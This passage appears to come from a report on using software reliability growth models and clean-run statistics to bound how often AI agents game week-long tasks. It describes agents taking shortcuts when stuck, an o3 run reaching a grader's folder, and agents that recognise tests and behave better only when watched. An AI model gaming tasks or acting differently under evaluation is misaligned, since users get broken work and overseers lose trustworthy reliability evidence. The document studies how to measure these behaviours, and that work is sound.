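| 101–400 | Forecast | 3.6 | 18.6 |

The expected number of events after t runs is 35.6(1 − e^(−0.0229t)) under the fitted Goel–Okumoto model and 14.3 × ln(1 + 0.084t) under the fitted Musa–Okumoto model. Goel–Okumoto implies that fewer than four events remain after 100 runs. The chance of at least one event in the 101st run is 7.8% under Goel–Okumoto and 12% under Musa–Okumoto.

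The curves fit the first 100 runs almost equally well, but they predict very different amounts of remaining work for the company. The chance of gaming would fall below 1% per run after about 190 runs in total under Goel–Okumoto, and after about 1,400 under Musa–Okumoto. Further repairs and runs would eventually show which curve is closer, but the company would have to decide before then whether to deploy the agent.

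Experience with ordinary software doesn't show which model to choose either. *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling* (2025) fitted six curves to the first half of each of its datasets. The Goel–Okumoto curve was not the best fit for any dataset, and the paper warns that a good fit to early data doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Littlewood and Strigini recommend running several models on the same data and trusting those whose earlier forecasts were accurate.

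### Do repairs remove the tendency to game?

Some fixes for gaming work much like fixes for software bugs. When Thaman blocked o3's access to the grader's folder, the agent solved the log search honestly. If a week-long task contained several separate ways to game it like this one, closing each could reduce the risk in the way Jelinski and Moranda assumed for software faults.

But an agent that is stuck may look for another shortcut when one is closed. Suppose a task has ten shortcuts, and an agent that meets an obstacle has a 5% chance of gaming as long as it can find any of them. Closing nine shortcuts would leave the chance at 5%, because the fault is the agent's tendency to game when stuck, which the repairs don't change. Jelinski–Moranda would instead forecast a 90% fall.

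Retraining could reduce that tendency, but it could also create new problems, such as an agent that hides its shortcuts better. Littlewood and Strigini note that most growth models assume perfect repairs or average out the bad ones, and that there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do. It is also hard to confirm that a repair worked. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) argues that language-model agents break a basic premise of reliability engineering, because the same input can produce very different behaviour in different contexts. One clean retest of the task that exposed a shortcut is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked. Even many clean retests, such as OpenAI's evaluations built from past incidents, mainly show that the agent no longer takes that particular shortcut.

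### Testing that resembles use

Growth models extrapolate from test results, so they work only if future use resembles the testing. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no way to use reliability measured in one environment to predict reliability in another. Agents have the same problem. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for example, was different in SWE-Marathon than in AISI's tests.

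Unlike ordinary software, an agent may behave better because someone is testing it. Suppose an agent games 5% of week-long runs in real use, but recognises 90% of tests and never games those it recognises. Its rate in testing would be 0.5%, a tenth of the true figure. If it also became better at recognising tests with each round of retraining, the company would see a convincing reliability growth curve even though the agent's behaviour in real use had not improved.

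The table shows how three common changes affect the assumptions.

| Change | Repairs remove faults and add none | Use resembles testing | The agent ignores being tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model release | Retraining may remove old shortcuts and introduce new ones | Users may give the new model harder work | The new model may recognise tests that the old one didn't |
| Longer tasks | Earlier repairs still hold, but new obstacles may lead to other shortcuts | Fails unless the tests get longer too | Probably little change |
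| A model that recognises evaluations | A repair may only appear to work | Fails even if the tasks are identical | Fails |

New releases cause the most trouble in practice because they are so frequent. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest treating an update as a repair and comparing failures before and after it. They add that evidence about a system expires when its model, data or tools change. For gaming, it would be safer to start a new curve with each release, since GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misbehaviour was much higher than its predecessor's, but the company would then have much less data for each forecast.

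### Work on language-model agents

No published study appears to have fitted a reliability growth model to gaming events by language-model agents. The closest use of the mathematics is in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which models an agent's run as a series of moves between states such as planning, calling a tool and retrying, ending in success or failure. If both outcomes are rare at each step, and failure is much rarer than success, the chance that the agent has succeeded by a given step follows the Goel–Okumoto curve. But the curve describes how long one run takes to succeed, with no repairs during the run, and the paper's only tests of it used simulated runs.

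Researchers have applied reliability growth models to self-driving cars, which also learn from data. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) fitted several to 51 months of Waymo's records of disengagements, when a car leaves autonomous mode. Correcting the models for their past errors improved the forecasts.

Pan and colleagues analysed 479 self-driving car disengagements reported by four companies between 2017 and 2019. Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance that independent events would produce, and once Pan and colleagues allowed for this, they could not distinguish a slight apparent fall in its rate per mile from no change. Gaming events also cluster, so a company that treated them as independent could mistake a few weeks with little gaming for improvement.

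*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a different approach that may suit agents better. Instead of forecasting a failure rate, it sets an upper limit on the chance that the next run will reveal a kind of failure that testers haven't seen before. A developer can check the limit after every run and stop testing when it is low enough, without invalidating the result. On records of real coding agents, the method gave tighter limits than standard methods did.

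This limit would not cover an agent that kept using a shortcut testers already knew about. The basic method also requires test tasks to be drawn independently from the same mix of tasks the agent will meet in use, though an extension allows the test mix to differ if the difference is known.

### Three hundred clean weeks

A company can avoid forecasting altogether by testing the final version of its agent and making no more repairs. Suppose that it completes n independent runs without a gaming event. If the true chance per run is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

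(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. A company therefore needs about 300 clean runs to claim that the chance of gaming is below 1% per week-long run. The exact figure is 299. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the same figure for a 1% rate of harmful answers to test prompts.

| Weekly chance the company wants to rule out | Clean week-long runs needed | Total agent time |
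|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 7 months |
| 1% | 299 | 5.7 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 57 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 57,000 years |

A company could finish the 299 runs in one week by running 299 copies of the agent at once, as long as the copies couldn't communicate. It would probably need more runs, because even an agent with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without an event. If one event occurred, the company would need 473 runs in total to make the same claim.

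Testers also can't repair the agent after each gaming event, restart the count and stop at the first clean series, because each restart gives the agent another chance to pass by luck. An agent with a 1% gaming rate has a 5% chance of passing on each try. If the repairs did nothing, it would have a 40% chance of passing within ten tries.

The bound is deliberately cautious, and a best guess would be lower. Littlewood and Strigini calculate what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after a clean period:

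chance that the next period is clean = clean time so far / (clean time so far + length of next period)

After one clean week, the chance that the next week will be clean is only 50%. The chance rises to 99% after 99 clean weeks and about 99.7% after 299. A company that already had strong evidence of safety could justify fewer runs, but its conclusion would then depend heavily on that evidence.

### Replacing long runs with short ones

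Six-hour runs would be easier to arrange than week-long ones. If the hazard is constant, about 8,350 clean six-hour runs support the same claim as 299 clean weeks. Both take about 50,000 hours of agent time, but a company could collect the shorter runs from tests it already does.

The substitution fails if the hazard rises. If it were ten times as high after the first day, a week would contain as much risk as 244 six-hour runs from the start of a project, not 28. The same 8,350 clean runs would then show only that the weekly chance is below about 8%. If the hazard falls during a run, the short tests overestimate the weekly risk, so the claim still holds. A company therefore needs to know only that the hazard doesn't rise, but current evidence doesn't establish this.

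In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli noted that if the failure rate changes during a mission, testers have to put the system into a state typical of each point in the mission and test it there, which takes even more testing. For agents, this would mean starting many tests from saved copies of runs that had already lasted for days.

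### The limits of testing for rare events

Butler and Finelli, at NASA, studied the testing of aircraft software that was allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that one copy under test would take more than a million years, on average, to fail once, and that ten thousand copies would take 114 years. Reliability growth models didn't help much. When they extended the trends from six experimental programs, they found that reaching the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

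A 1% chance of gaming per week is a far easier target to test, since it equals about 6 in 100,000 per hour, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. Testing can support such a claim if a company is willing to pay for it. But if the company wanted to limit the chance of an attack like the one on Hugging Face to one in a million per week, it would need to demonstrate a rate that Butler and Finelli considered infeasible to test. Clean runs can therefore provide useful evidence about ordinary gaming, but very little about the worst events.

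Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They denied ever proposing a fixed limit on what testing could show, such as a failure chance of 1 in 10,000, though other writers had credited them with one. They said the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. Faster computers had since made very long simulated tests practical, but they thought this shifted the doubt to other questions, such as whether the test set-up and the method of judging results could be trusted.

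These doubts are serious for gaming. If a judge catches only 70% of gaming, a company needs 427 runs with no detected gaming, not 299, to claim a rate below 1%. If the agent in the earlier example recognises 90% of tests, it has a 22% chance of passing all 299 runs despite gaming 5% of real runs. More test runs would eventually expose that agent, but not one that recognised every test.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that people can rarely be certain of a claim about reliability, so they should state how confident they are. Suppose an expert is 95% sure that an agent's weekly chance of gaming is at most 1%, and can say nothing about the remaining 5%. In the worst case, the agent would always game if the expert were wrong, and the overall weekly chance would be about 6%. More runs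 without gaming would reduce this figure only if they also addressed the expert's reasons for doubt.

### Getting more from each test

Harder tests can provide more evidence per run. Kaur, who works at a security company, compares how often a risky model and a safe one would fail a test. If the risky model fails 90% of the time and the safe one 10% of the time, a single pass cuts the odds that the model is risky by a factor of nine. If ordinary prompts make the risky model fail once in 1,000 tries and the safe one once in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 passes without a failure to provide as much evidence. Reliability engineers use a related method called accelerated testing, in which they create the conditions most likely to cause failures.

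For gaming, those conditions are probably obstacles with a shortcut nearby. If obstacles account for all the risk and a typical week contains 28 of them, keeping the weekly chance of gaming below 1% requires a chance below about 0.036% at each obstacle. Showing this would still take about 8,350 clean trials, as before, but each trial would need only the obstacle, without the six hours of work around it. At 15 minutes per trial, the tests would take about 2,100 hours of agent time instead of 50,000. The company would first have to count the obstacles in real week-long runs and show that an agent treats an obstacle in a short test as it would on the fifth day of a project.
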